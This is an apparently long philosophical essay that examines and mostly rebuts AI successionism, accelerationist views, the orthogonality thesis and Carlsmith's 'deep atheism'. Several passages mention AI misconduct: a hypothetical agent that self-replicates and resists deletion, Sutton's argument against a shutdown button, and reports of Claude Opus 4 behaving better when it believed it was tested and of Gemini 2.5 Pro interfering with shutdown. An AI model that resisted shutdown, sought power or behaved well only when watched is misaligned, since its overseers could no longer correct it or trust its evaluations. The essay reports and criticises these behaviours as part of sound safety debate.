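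The case for competition rests on results, such as the poor record of centrally planned economies in supplying what people wanted, and doesn't depend on Fisher or England. But in other cases, results count against competition. Fishing fleets that compete without limits can empty a sea that catch quotas would have protected, because each captain gains from an extra catch and all share the loss. Biology doesn't support a general rule in favour of decentralisation either. A body stays alive partly by restraining its own cells, and cancer begins when some escape that restraint.

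The notes also argue that society is too complex for anyone to foresee what a regulation will do, but then nobody can foresee what will happen without the regulation either. Defenders can reply that competition doesn't require foresight, because people discover mistakes and correct them. Correction works well when mistakes are small and reversible, as when a company withdraws a bad product, but it would work much less well for an AI agent that had copied itself onto thousands of computers and resisted deletion.

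Anyone who values variety also has a reason to support some limits on AI. A few companies build the most capable systems, and rules against monopolies could keep that number from shrinking. If a single AI system outcompeted every company and government, it would end the experimentation that the notes defend, even if it won in a free market.

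## Should people accept AI as their successor because it is the next stage of nature?

Successionism, a term coined by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, is the view that AI should, or may acceptably, replace humans as the beings that shape the future. Some successionists share e/acc's belief that physics has a direction. Another successionist, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, relies instead on a history of the universe in which AI comes next. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards.

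In a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Richard Sutton about AI succeeding humanity. Sutton argued that this is inevitable, then gave separate reasons for welcoming it.

### Is succession inevitable?

The argument for inevitability has four parts:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
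3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. Augmented humans might still be people, so even if every step of his argument holds, it doesn't show that machines will replace us.

People are divided, but they can restrain a technology without a world government. In 1987, states that disagreed about much else signed the Montreal Protocol, and they went on to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is harder to restrain because it is worth far more money, but only a few companies build the most capable systems, so an agreement would need fewer parties.

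Researchers have so far built capable systems without working out how intelligence works. If anything, this makes succession easier, because nobody has to wait for the theory. AI has also already gone beyond human level in Go. Patel mentions that AlphaGo surpassed human players and that its successor, AlphaZero, beats AlphaGo every time. But whether researchers go on to build superintelligence in every field is partly up to them and their governments, so the prediction that they will depends on the claim that people can't coordinate to stop it.

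The claim that intelligence brings power is the weakest. Humans dominate chimpanzees partly because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans seldom rule the others. Wealth and office also depend on laws, allies and the desire to have them. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a very intelligent system could have the goal of leaving power with people. Sutton could reply that even if only a few AI systems seek power, those few will end up with most of it. That is a serious worry, but the outcome depends on what people do about those systems.

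Sutton says that all four steps "seem clear and sure to happen". If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. Succession could still happen in some other way, but this argument would no longer show that it is inevitable. The argument also doesn't specify when succession would happen. It could be next year or in ten thousand years, and the difference would matter a great deal to everyone born in between.

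An outcome can be certain without being good. Everyone now alive will die, but people still wear seat belts to avoid dying sooner. Sutton accepts this, since he says succession could turn out well or badly and asks how people should feel about it.

Others stop asking whether people should accept AI as their successor because they think it is inevitable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a large company and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said that this wasn't his preferred outcome but that nobody could stop superintelligence now. When the people who build a technology say that nobody can stop it, they are partly predicting their own behaviour. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Teslo's observation that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.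 Laws and treaties sometimes solve coordination problems like this one.

### From dust to designed entities

Sutton's main reason for welcoming AI is that he sees it as the next great stage in the development of the universe. He asks people to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this.

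Sutton himself describes the latest stage as a break with biological evolution. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, as parents can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers, he says, understand what they make, so they can change it in new ways and at different speeds. In the future he imagines, AIs design further AIs and may not replicate at all. Biological evolution needs reproduction and inheritance, so his account gives little support to the claim that AI is the next step in evolution. He describes a change from the natural to the artificial, in the contrast sense of "natural". Designed entities are the next stage of nature only in the inclusive sense, and a future without them would be part of nature in that sense too.

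Sutton's line between replication and design is also less clear than he suggests. Earlier in the interview, he wondered whether an AI with extra computing power should spawn copies of itself to learn things elsewhere and report back. Those copies would be replicators, and selection could act on them. He warned that an AI that absorbed what a copy had learned might also absorb viruses or hidden goals that could change or destroy it. People who approved of an AI as their heir therefore couldn't be sure its values would last. Today's models aren't designed in his sense either, because their developers don't understand them the way an engineer understands a bridge.

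A bigger problem for successionists is that the earlier stages didn't replace one another. Stars went on shining after planets formed around them, and life spread across a planet without destroying it. The same is true of the physicist Max Tegmark's three versions of life, which Shapiro (2026) summarises in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Life 1.0 is largely fixed by its genes, Life 2.0 (mainly humans) can also learn and pass on ideas, and Life 3.0 would be machines that can redesign their own hardware as well. Bacteria, which belong to Life 1.0, still vastly outnumber humans, who couldn't digest their food properly without them, so Life 2.0 hasn't made Life 1.0 obsolete, as the version numbers might suggest. If the history of the universe sets any precedent, it is for new things existing alongside old ones.

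A stage of nature is not better just because it comes later. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually, but that does not make a dark universe better than the present one.

Some successionists describe humanity as having the task of creating AI, rather than as a stage that comes before it. Ginevra Lily Davis writes in her essay *The Silicon Man*, which Teslo quotes, that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Evolution explains why people have hands and brains, but these didn't evolve for a future purpose, just as beavers didn't evolve to provide ponds for frogs. In October 2026 Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post that Torres reproduces in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. It has that job because a programmer gave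 it one, and people aren't enough like artefacts for the comparison to work.

### Is AI humanity's child?

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as strangers and be horrified. He found it puzzling that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. If it is a choice, facts about where AI comes from don't settle it, and calling AI our offspring can't be evidence that we should accept it as our successor.

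Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough. The Nazis were human, he said, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. His objection rests on how the heirs would behave, so it works even if AI systems truly are humanity's children.

Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that humanity's poor record makes him open to change. But having little influence is an odd reason to give it up. Patel pointed out that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

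Sutton then appealed to humility. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future should go the way one wants, because people with different plans will come into conflict. He would rather people worked on their own lives and families. However, building a successor imposes a future on everyone at least as much as declining to build one does. Sutton also said it was very important that any change be voluntary. A succession that most people didn't want would fail that condition, however impressive the successor was.

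The comparison with children appears again in David A. Price's 2025 Wall Street Journal essay. In the passages that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, Sutton asks whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be appalled. But a child is a person with a life to lose, and nobody has established that an AI system is one too. Children are also easier to keep in check without such a button, because they are weak for years, grow up among people who correct them, and can't copy themselves as software can.

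Patel drew a different lesson from parenthood. He argued that parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president, but they try to bring up honest children who will refuse to do harm, and developers could try to do the same with AI. When Sutton asked whether there are universal values everyone can agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

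Price also asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". A person can agree with that and still object to wiping out humanity, because the victims would lose their lives and everything they cared about.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a podcast called The Trajectory, would hand the future only to a "worthy successor." An AI would not qualify just by defeating humanity. It would have to be a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next.

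Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York where Faggella explained what he wants to preserve. He compares consciousness, by which he means the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have forms of bliss that people can't imagine, he asks, shouldn't people let it? For Faggella, a worthy successor therefore has to be conscious and has to extend what he calls *potentia*. Shapiro, who once held similar views, takes this to mean something like "the spark of life". Spinoza used the same word for the power with which each thing strives to persist, and Faggella seems to have in mind the growing range of powers that living things have acquired.

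This explains why he ranks the process of life above the human species, since he sees any species as one temporary form of that process. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, an episode of his podcast series on worthy successors, Faggella introduces a cosmologist who regards humanity as an expression of a larger creative process rather than the centre of value. Faggella has mocked the hope of keeping humans in charge for ever as an "eternal hominid kingdom", and he has a point, since no species has stayed the same for ever.

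One gap in the argument from the flame is that nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. If people handed the future to a machine that behaved brilliantly but felt nothing, the flame would go out, which is the worst possible result by Faggella's own standard. The loss would also be irreversible, so anyone who accepts his values should first want very strong evidence that the machine is conscious.

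The torch image has another gap, because a torch can light another and go on burning. If the aim is to spread consciousness, humans and conscious machines could both exist, so Faggella needs a further reason for people to give up control. Torres (2026), a critic of this view, suggests one in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres thinks superior posthumans would have no use for humans and would want the resources humans consume. But if a successor would let people die because they were in its way, that is a reason not to build it, and perhaps to doubt that it was worthy.

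Critics also doubt that any single word can capture what makes the future good. If "complexity" means how hard something is to describe, random noise has the most of it. If the good is whatever keeps the universe furthest from disorder, the best universe might be frozen and motionless. One of Faggella's defenders replies that *potentia* isn't a quantity to maximise, but means life becoming richer in ways that respect people's individuality. The defender sees the worthy-successor project as an inquiry into which processes should govern the future, without assuming that AI will take humanity's place. This view is more attractive, but it gives up the claim that made Faggella's position distinctive, and it would require a successor to ask people before taking their place.

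### How far has successionism spread?

The symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. According to Vox, its guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition.

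Vox concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. An invitation-only event devoted to the idea is limited evidence of that, and not everyone who attended agreed with the idea. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to say that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him.

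Other reports, none of which includes a survey, also describe a small group with influential members. Price's essay called them "cheerful apocalyptics." Among them was Google co-founder Larry Page, who in 2015 accused Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans against digital minds. Landymore's summary is titled *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but its text says only that some of these figures are "pretty okay" with the prospect. Teslo, who moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it, but doesn't think the position is common.

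The number of successionists also depends on who counts as one. Torres complains that the word "successionism" hides a larger group who want humans to become posthuman, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and who often dislike the idea of separate machines taking over. The investor Peter Thiel may be one of them. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive. He hesitated for some time, said yes, and then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies and minds.

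A milder and more widespread view, held by supporters of a "handover", is that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to an AI system. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a dispute between AI companies over the idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI (*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro, 2026). He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Meta's Alexandr Wang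 and OpenAI's Sam Altman have also warned against handing over society or losing control.

Adding these groups together would be a mistake. The engineer whom Teslo quoted expected a handover because he saw no alternative except perhaps extinction. He didn't think AI deserved to rule, or that ruling was its place in nature. Mowshowitz likewise opposes a handover but knows of no better plan except not building superintelligent AI. People like these might change their minds if someone showed them a workable alternative, but Faggella's reasons would still apply.

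### The forest and the plastic trees

One critic of successionism compares it to a stranger telling a walker in a forest that people could use plastic plants and drones to build a forest far "forestier" than any real one. The walker prefers real plants because they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The stranger promises plastic plants that do more of each of these, and calls the walker's attachment backward.

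The walker can't list everything that makes the forest worth having, so a forest built from the list will leave something out. The critic thinks the same goes for love, happiness and meaning. An AI system that maximised the features of happiness people had managed to write down might leave out something important. This is a good objection to replacing humans with whatever scores highest on some measure, such as intelligence.

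One reader replied that making the story's trees plastic was cheating. The reader pointed out that today's forests are already poorer than they were, since loggers have cut down 96% of the old-growth redwoods on the American West Coast and an invasive fungus has nearly eliminated the American chestnut. The reader imagined a forest with trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, glowing mushrooms to light the way and no mosquitoes. Most people who love forests would be delighted with it, though this reader wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth.

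The reply shows that a replacement can be an improvement and that refusing all change would be foolish. But the imagined forest is better by the standards of people who love forests, and they will still be there to enjoy it. An AI successor would have to be better by the standards of the people it replaced. Unlike trees, those people can refuse, and most of them want to go on living and to see their children do so.

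The critic therefore defends a kind of territoriality. People may protect themselves and keep their goals simply because the goals are theirs, without first proving that their existence is optimal. The strongest objection is that anyone could use the same argument. The founders of AI companies could use it to justify continuing to build, and an AI system could use it to justify taking the whole universe. If people have a right to the future merely because they already hold power, that looks like "might makes right", and someone else will hold that power some day.

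The answer is correct about the symmetry. A permission to pursue one's own goals doesn't oblige anyone else to give way, including developers and machines. But it is enough to reject the successionist claim that people ought to step aside. To justify restraining a developer, critics need a further principle, such as that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent. This principle is widely accepted for drugs and reactors, and it doesn't depend on who has more power.

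The reader who imagined the better forest also describes someone who, decades from now, has come to know a compassionate and poetic AI system and prefers it to any child as a descendant. Even if people expect to reach that view on reflection, perhaps they shouldn't adopt it today, because they don't know that they will reach it. The example is a reason to keep the question open until such an AI system exists and people can get to know it. It also concerns one person's own descendants, and choosing not to have children is very different from choosing that nobody else's children should inherit the world.

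### Partiality towards humans

People usually think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers' children, regardless of which are more talented. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery, a prominent opponent of successionism, defends a similar partiality towards humans. If such partiality is legitimate, an AI being cleverer, kinder or happier than people would not by itself mean that people should let it replace them.

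Page called this partiality "speciesism", which likens it to racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams had examined the comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published in 2006. He observed that racists usually offer a reason beyond race itself for how they treat others, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, and that these reasons turn out to be false or irrelevant. But people openly treat "she is a human being" as a reason in itself, and they don't need a false theory to support it.

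Bernard Williams also rejected the point of view that Sutton invites people to take. He thought that there is no cosmic point of view from which human life could be either important or unimportant, so people who think humans matter most to the universe make the same mistake as those who reply that humans are insignificant to it. We can only judge from our own point of view, and from that point of view human life matters a great deal. A successionist who says that AI matters more "on the cosmic level" still has to explain to whom it matters more.

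He tested the idea by imagining well-meaning aliens who know far more than people do and arrive to manage human affairs for the best. He thought people could reasonably resist even if the aliens reasoned impartially, and that they might ask a human who defended the aliens which side he was on.

That question should make readers a little uneasy, since leaders have used it to silence opponents of unjust wars. Loyalty has limits, so a father may feed his own daughter first but may not steal another child's food for her. Similarly, if a conscious AI system already existed, favoring humans wouldn't entitle people to be cruel to it. But a successor that nobody has built has no life to lose, so declining to build it is not like stealing a child's food.

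Faggella could answer that the absence of the bliss such a successor would have felt is itself a loss. Some philosophers think it is bad to leave happy beings uncreated. But that principle implies that couples do wrong whenever they decide against having another child who would be happy, and few people believe that.

The argument from partiality has less force for anyone who doesn't feel it. One reader of the forest story felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AI systems, since neither would share the reader's values. Nobody can argue such a person into caring about distant descendants. But this indifference would not justify replacing people who are alive now, or overriding the many people who care what happens to their families.

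### If humans were artificial too

None of the main objections depends on humans being natural. If historians discovered that aliens had designed the first humans in a laboratory, people would be descended from artefacts, but they would still have lives to lose and children to protect. Patel would still be right that an heir can be dangerous, Sutton's condition that change be voluntary would still apply, and nobody would yet know whether AI systems were conscious. Bernard Williams's loyalty to human beings as the group he belonged to would not depend on how the group began.

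The forest story comes closest to depending on the forest being natural, because much of its appeal lies in the contrast between living trees and plastic ones, and people tend to prefer natural things even when the alternative is identical. But the story works just as well with something people made. Venetians could refuse a developer's offer to demolish Venice and build a city with more canals, more bridges and better drains, even though people built Venice too.

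## Would advanced intelligence have good goals by nature?

Patel objected to AI succession because the AI successors might behave badly. If intelligence led to good goals by itself, this danger would shrink as AI systems became more capable, and deferring to them would be safer. "By nature" here has the characteristic sense, so the question is whether highly intelligent things would typically have good goals.

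### What is possible and what is likely

The **orthogonality thesis**, which Bostrom set out alongside instrumental convergence, is that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "intelligence" means only skill at achieving goals. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The word "almost" is needed because a mind with very little memory couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

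The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, not which minds people will build. Someone can therefore accept it and still expect AI systems to have good goals, because developers train them to. The claim that bad goals are likely needs a further premise about how minds get their goals.

One such premise is that good goals are rare. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines shaking a box of sand. If only a sandcastle counts as good, the result will almost certainly not be good. But he points out that the rarity of good outcomes depends on one's values, since someone who cares only about avoiding suffering will be content with nearly any arrangement of sand. Evidence can also quickly outweigh a low starting probability. Most people aren't called Joe, for example, but it takes little evidence to conclude that Carlsmith is. Developers also don't choose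 a system's goals at random.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, has a better argument. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and it can learn from the failure. But nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and the wrong behaviour later. Training may therefore produce competence more reliably than good goals. How often it produces bad goals, and how bad the results are, still depends on the training.

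Selecting for an outcome can leave open how organisms achieve it, as an experiment that Yudkowsky likes to cite shows. The biologist Michael Wade selected beetles for living in small populations, and Yudkowsky says that they adapted by eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper and found that, on average, these beetles ate fewer of the young than the control group did. But the populations differed greatly in how they stayed small. Some did become more cannibalistic, while others developed more slowly or had fewer young.

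### Land's drive towards intelligence

The philosopher Nick Land, whose writing inspired parts of accelerationism, rejects the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the only ends that last are self-preservation, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent, which most writers treat as means to other goals. In his view, every final goal nature has produced is an exaggeration of something that was useful for survival. He also thinks an AI that improves its own intelligence without restraint will defeat any AI that serves an outside goal.

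An AI system whose ultimate goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to become more intelligent. If it and a rival both double their resources every year, it can wait until it has no rivals before making any paperclips, so its goal doesn't put it at a disadvantage. A system whose goal is to care for people has to spend some of its resources now, because people need food and protection. Competition may therefore select against kindness, which is a serious worry, but it doesn't eliminate every goal except intelligence.

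Land's account of where goals come from also counts against his conclusion. Curiosity and parental love presumably evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But people now study prime numbers and adopt strangers' children for reasons that have little to do with survival. If useful traits can become ends in themselves, there can be many ends, and some can persist after they stop being useful.

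Land also makes a more philosophical argument, based on a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict, because only someone who had taken it could follow the reasoning. Land thinks refusing this pill is self-defeating, because anyone who argues for refusing relies on thought while ranking something else above it. But Gandhi can trust his reasoning about facts without trusting whatever values the pill would give him. A person can reason well and still turn down a drug that would make them brilliant but indifferent to their children.

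Even if Land is right about which goals last, they may not be good for anyone but the systems that have them. A system that wanted only to survive and grow more intelligent would have no reason to protect people who were no longer useful to it, and it might want the space and energy they depend on. Land dismisses this worry as an expression of fear, not an argument. The worry is not evidence that his prediction is false, but it is a good reason not to help the prediction come true. He also argues that people should build superior minds before working on other problems, because such minds would be better at solving any problem. But that ability would help people only if the minds wanted to help them.

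In another essay, Carlsmith says that people who worship strength mistakenly infer that an outcome was right because power brought it about ("might made it is, therefore it was ought"). He asks whether they would still approve if the strongest thing put people in prison camps, or was a grey goo that copied itself and ate their mothers. He thinks very few accelerationists would.

### Would a rational mind discover morality?

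Moral realists believe that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants. Some hope that a sufficiently rational AI would discover these truths, much as it would mathematical truths, and act on them. On this view, the paperclip machine would realise that its goal was an accident of its training, ask what it really ought to do, and stop making paperclips.

Carlsmith, who doubts moral realism but doesn't rule it out, objects that one common version offers no such hope. If moral truths have no influence on the natural world, nothing connects them with the intuitions that evolution gave us, and people are no better placed to know them than the paperclip machine is. On another version, reason gives minds access to moral truths, so we should expect people, aliens and AI systems to come to agree about morality once they are all intelligent enough.

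Even if they did agree, they might not act accordingly. People often accept that they should give more to charity but don't do it. An AI system could likewise know what is right without caring about it. As Carlsmith notes, realists who accept this possibility can't expect intelligence alone to make an AI system good.

A realist can reply that a fully rational being would be moved by the reasons it recognised. Łukasz Stafiniak and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, develop this reply in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026). They accept that the orthogonality thesis may hold for intelligence, understood as the ability to pursue a goal effectively, but deny that it holds for rationality, which includes examining one's own goals. In their view, moral truths concern what it is to have a perspective among others who have their own, so a mind that understands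 its own situation can discover these truths by reflection.

But understanding another being's perspective doesn't require caring about that being, as successful con artists show. Stafiniak and Claude recognise a version of this problem. A system could respond to moral reasons only when doing so served its other goals, yet look from the outside exactly like a system committed to those reasons. They say that nobody yet has the tools to tell which kind developers are building. Their distinction therefore replaces one open question, whether rational minds would be good, with another, whether intelligent machines would be rational in this demanding sense.

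### Carlsmith's deep atheism

Carlsmith calls the outlook behind many of these worries **deep atheism**, a basic mistrust of Nature and of bare intelligence. Ordinary, or "shallow", atheists deny that a good and all-powerful God exists. Deep atheists also refuse to put that kind of trust in anything else merely because it is natural or intelligent. Carlsmith's main example is Yudkowsky, who added to Mill's list of nature's cruelties when he wrote of his anger at a world that permits deaths like that of his nineteen-year-old brother.

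If a perfect God had made everything, people could expect whatever exists to be good in some way, even if they couldn't see how. Without God, they lose that reason for optimism, and nature is probably indifferent to what they value. Intelligence is part of nature and no more trustworthy than the rest of it. It helps an agent achieve its goals, but those goals come from elsewhere. Evolution happened to give people a capacity for love and friendship. If training gives an AI system worse goals, greater intelligence will only make it better at achieving them.

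Carlsmith illustrates misplaced trust with Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska and said he loved them, until one killed and ate him. The film-maker Werner Herzog thought Treadwell had ignored the "overwhelming indifference" of nature. But the fact that one man misjudged bears isn't evidence about everything that people didn't make.

Carlsmith therefore separates two ideas that Yudkowsky tends to combine. Anyone who follows the evidence must accept that reality could be as bad as the evidence allows, but that doesn't mean people should be suspicious of everything. Constant vigilance has drawbacks, and people can have strong evidence that a parent or an institution is reliable. In the final essay of his series, Carlsmith says he largely shares the mistrust of nature and bare intelligence, but thinks people should decide case by case how far to trust something.

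### When the mistrust reaches people

A week after introducing deep atheism, Carlsmith published *An even deeper atheism*, which asks why the mistrust should extend no further than machines. Yudkowsky thinks human value is so fragile that losing one part of it could ruin everything. For example, future minds that still felt pleasure but had lost the capacity for boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever.

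The usual explanation is that a slightly wrong measure of value can work well in ordinary cases but fail badly when a system searches much more widely for high scores. Suppose an AI system scores each plan by its true value plus an error. Among ordinary plans, true values range from 0 to 10 and errors from −1 to 1. The plan with a true value of 10 scores at least 9, so whichever plan the system chooses must have a true value of at least 8. Now suppose the system uses the same measure but searches much more widely, and finds a strange plan with a true value of 0 and an error of 50. It will choose that plan, because a score of 50 is higher than any ordinary plan can get.

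This argument applies to people too, because their values also differ. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a life in a machine that gave them perfect but unreal experiences, which Yudkowsky would consider a disaster. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness agree on most everyday choices with those who want only to minimise suffering, but with unlimited power the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. If any small difference in values is fatal, each person should fear everyone else, and even their own future self, whose values might have changed after reading a book.

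Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, but he uses it to suggest that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is partly about the balance of power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions stop any one person from imposing their values on everyone. This is also a reason to be wary of remedies that concentrate power. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, wanted a "Gardener" over the universe to protect human values from destructive competition, although he recognised that central control could produce another Stalin.

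Dividing power among several AI systems wouldn't be enough by itself to protect people. If one system wanted staples, another wanted thumbtacks and none cared about people, they might make peace with one another and still leave no room for humans. Carlsmith concludes that those with good values need enough power to protect those values, though not total control.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected to the stronger claim that adding powerful beings with different values always makes people worse off. If that were true, ordinary population growth would make each of us worse off, since every new person has different values and reduces our share of power. Yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion for that reason. The objection works as long as the newcomers can gain from cooperating. It is weaker for AI systems that could overpower everyone else, and the reader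 accepts that a coalition of AI systems against humans could be disastrous.

Stafiniak and Claude argue that value can't be fragile in Yudkowsky's sense. If people as different as Aztec priests and modern Norwegians would reach similar values after enough reflection, then those values don't depend on a particular starting point. If they wouldn't, there is no single set of human values for an AI to miss. Neither half of this argument offers much reassurance about AI. Aztecs and Norwegians share a biology and a long childhood among other people, which a machine lacks. And even if people's values never converged, an AI that killed everyone would be bad by nearly all of their values. Stafiniak and Claude's worry that a powerful system could hold terrible values confidently and make them permanent is more persuasive.

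### Respect without deference

In *On green* (March 2024), Carlsmith defended respect and receptivity towards what one did not make, an attitude that deep atheists tend to overlook. He calls it "green", after one of the colours in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. One of his examples is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who could use magic to keep off the rain but lets it fall. People also value friendship and discovery partly because other people and the world can surprise them, and total control would spoil this.

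Carlsmith then imagines meeting an envoy from an alien civilisation billions of years old. He would be afraid and want to know its intentions, but he also thinks he should listen carefully and be willing to learn, including from its judgement of humans. He compares people in this position to children among adults, some of whom may be abusive, and warns that "you can't just trust or defer to their values either". People can therefore respect an intelligent machine and still refuse to obey it.

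This kind of respect is also useful in practice. Carlsmith complains that people often reduce an advanced AI to a goal and an amount of power, although real minds have histories and peculiarities. Someone who studies how a language model learned from human writing may notice things this picture leaves out.

He is much more doubtful about looking to nature for guidance because, like Mill, he thinks whatever people choose to do is part of nature. But he also points out that deep atheists' own values came from nature. They can reply that they follow these values because they care about them, not because they are natural. That is a reasonable answer, but it means they can't distrust all of nature from a standpoint outside it.

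### Trust and distrust as attitudes

Deep atheism may be closer to a temperament than to a theory. In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that a parent who loses a child to cancer may come to see the whole universe as harsher, despite learning little about how common childhood cancer is. C. S. Lewis, a devout Christian, began to wonder after his wife's death whether God was evil. Someone can therefore believe in God and still have the mistrust Carlsmith describes, so "atheism" is a slightly misleading name for it.

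Nielsen prefers what he calls optimistic cosmism. He grants that the universe appears indifferent, but finds it surprising and valuable that creatures as small as humans can understand parts of it and make those parts safer. They are protected by immune systems and by the courts and cities they have built. He is less sure that this will last, because some future technology may destroy every civilisation that invents it. He also notes that people could only find themselves in a universe that allows them to exist, so their survival so far is weak evidence that the universe is friendly.

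He also suggests that friendliness and hostility may be parochial ideas. They come easily to humans and many other mammals, but sharks show little that we would recognise as friendliness, and amoebas show even less. A more general objection is that people who trust or distrust nature are both treating it as a person. Someone who feels betrayed by nature still imagines that it could have been loyal, so a more thorough atheist would give up both attitudes.

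Goel, of York University, shows that the word "trust" can mean quite different things. A person may trust a friend to collect them from the airport, a car to stop when they brake, and the sun to rise tomorrow, but only the friend has agreed to do anything. Carlsmith can reply that he means something closer to trusting the car or the sun, since he calls a thing trustworthy if people can count on it to turn out well. Trust in this sense doesn't require nature to be a person, but it does require people to say what they are counting on. They can rely on the sunrise and still doubt the weather forecast, so it makes little sense to have a single level of trust in "nature".

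An AI agent falls somewhere between the friend and the car. It can say it agrees to a request, but its operators may not know whether the agreement will affect what it does later. In his final essay, Carlsmith also separates trust from affection. A father may love his five-year-old son without letting him manage the family's money. Similarly, people can admire an AI system, or even care about it, without giving it control.

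### Evidence about a particular system

Whether someone looks at the stars with wonder or horror should not affect how they judge an AI system. Their judgement should depend on evidence of what behaviour its developers rewarded, what else might have earned the same reward, and what the system does when its apparent goal conflicts with what people want.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals if a system with bad goals would behave about as well. Suppose a system is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and good systems pass a test 95% of the time. If bad systems pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability of good goals from 50% to about 83%. But if bad systems can recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to about 51%.

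An AI's behaviour can mislead researchers about its goals. Claude Opus 4 behaved better in Anthropic's blackmail experiment when it concluded that it was being tested, and bad behaviour may come from unclear instructions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's interference with shutdown apparently did. Researchers learn more by changing one feature of a situation at a time, such as the instructions or what the system stands to gain, than by counting good and bad results.

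Developers could also test the larger theories by training several systems to have different goals and then making all of them more capable without rewarding any particular goal. If Land is right, the systems would increasingly pursue their own survival and intelligence. If the hopeful realist is right, they would move towards the same moral conclusions and act on them. If their goals stayed different, both views would look less likely. The systems would need to learn from different material, however, because systems trained on the same human writing might agree about morality simply because they learned it from that writing.

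Researchers would also have to compare a system's statements about what is right with what it does when doing right would mean giving something up. A record of small tasks may contain few such choices. An agent that has ordered stock honestly for a shop for a year may never have had anything to gain from cheating. If the owner then gives the agent access to the shop's bank account, it will have opportunities that its record doesn't cover, so the owner would be wise to start with a low spending limit.

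## What follows for machines, and for AI goals, if nature deserves protection?

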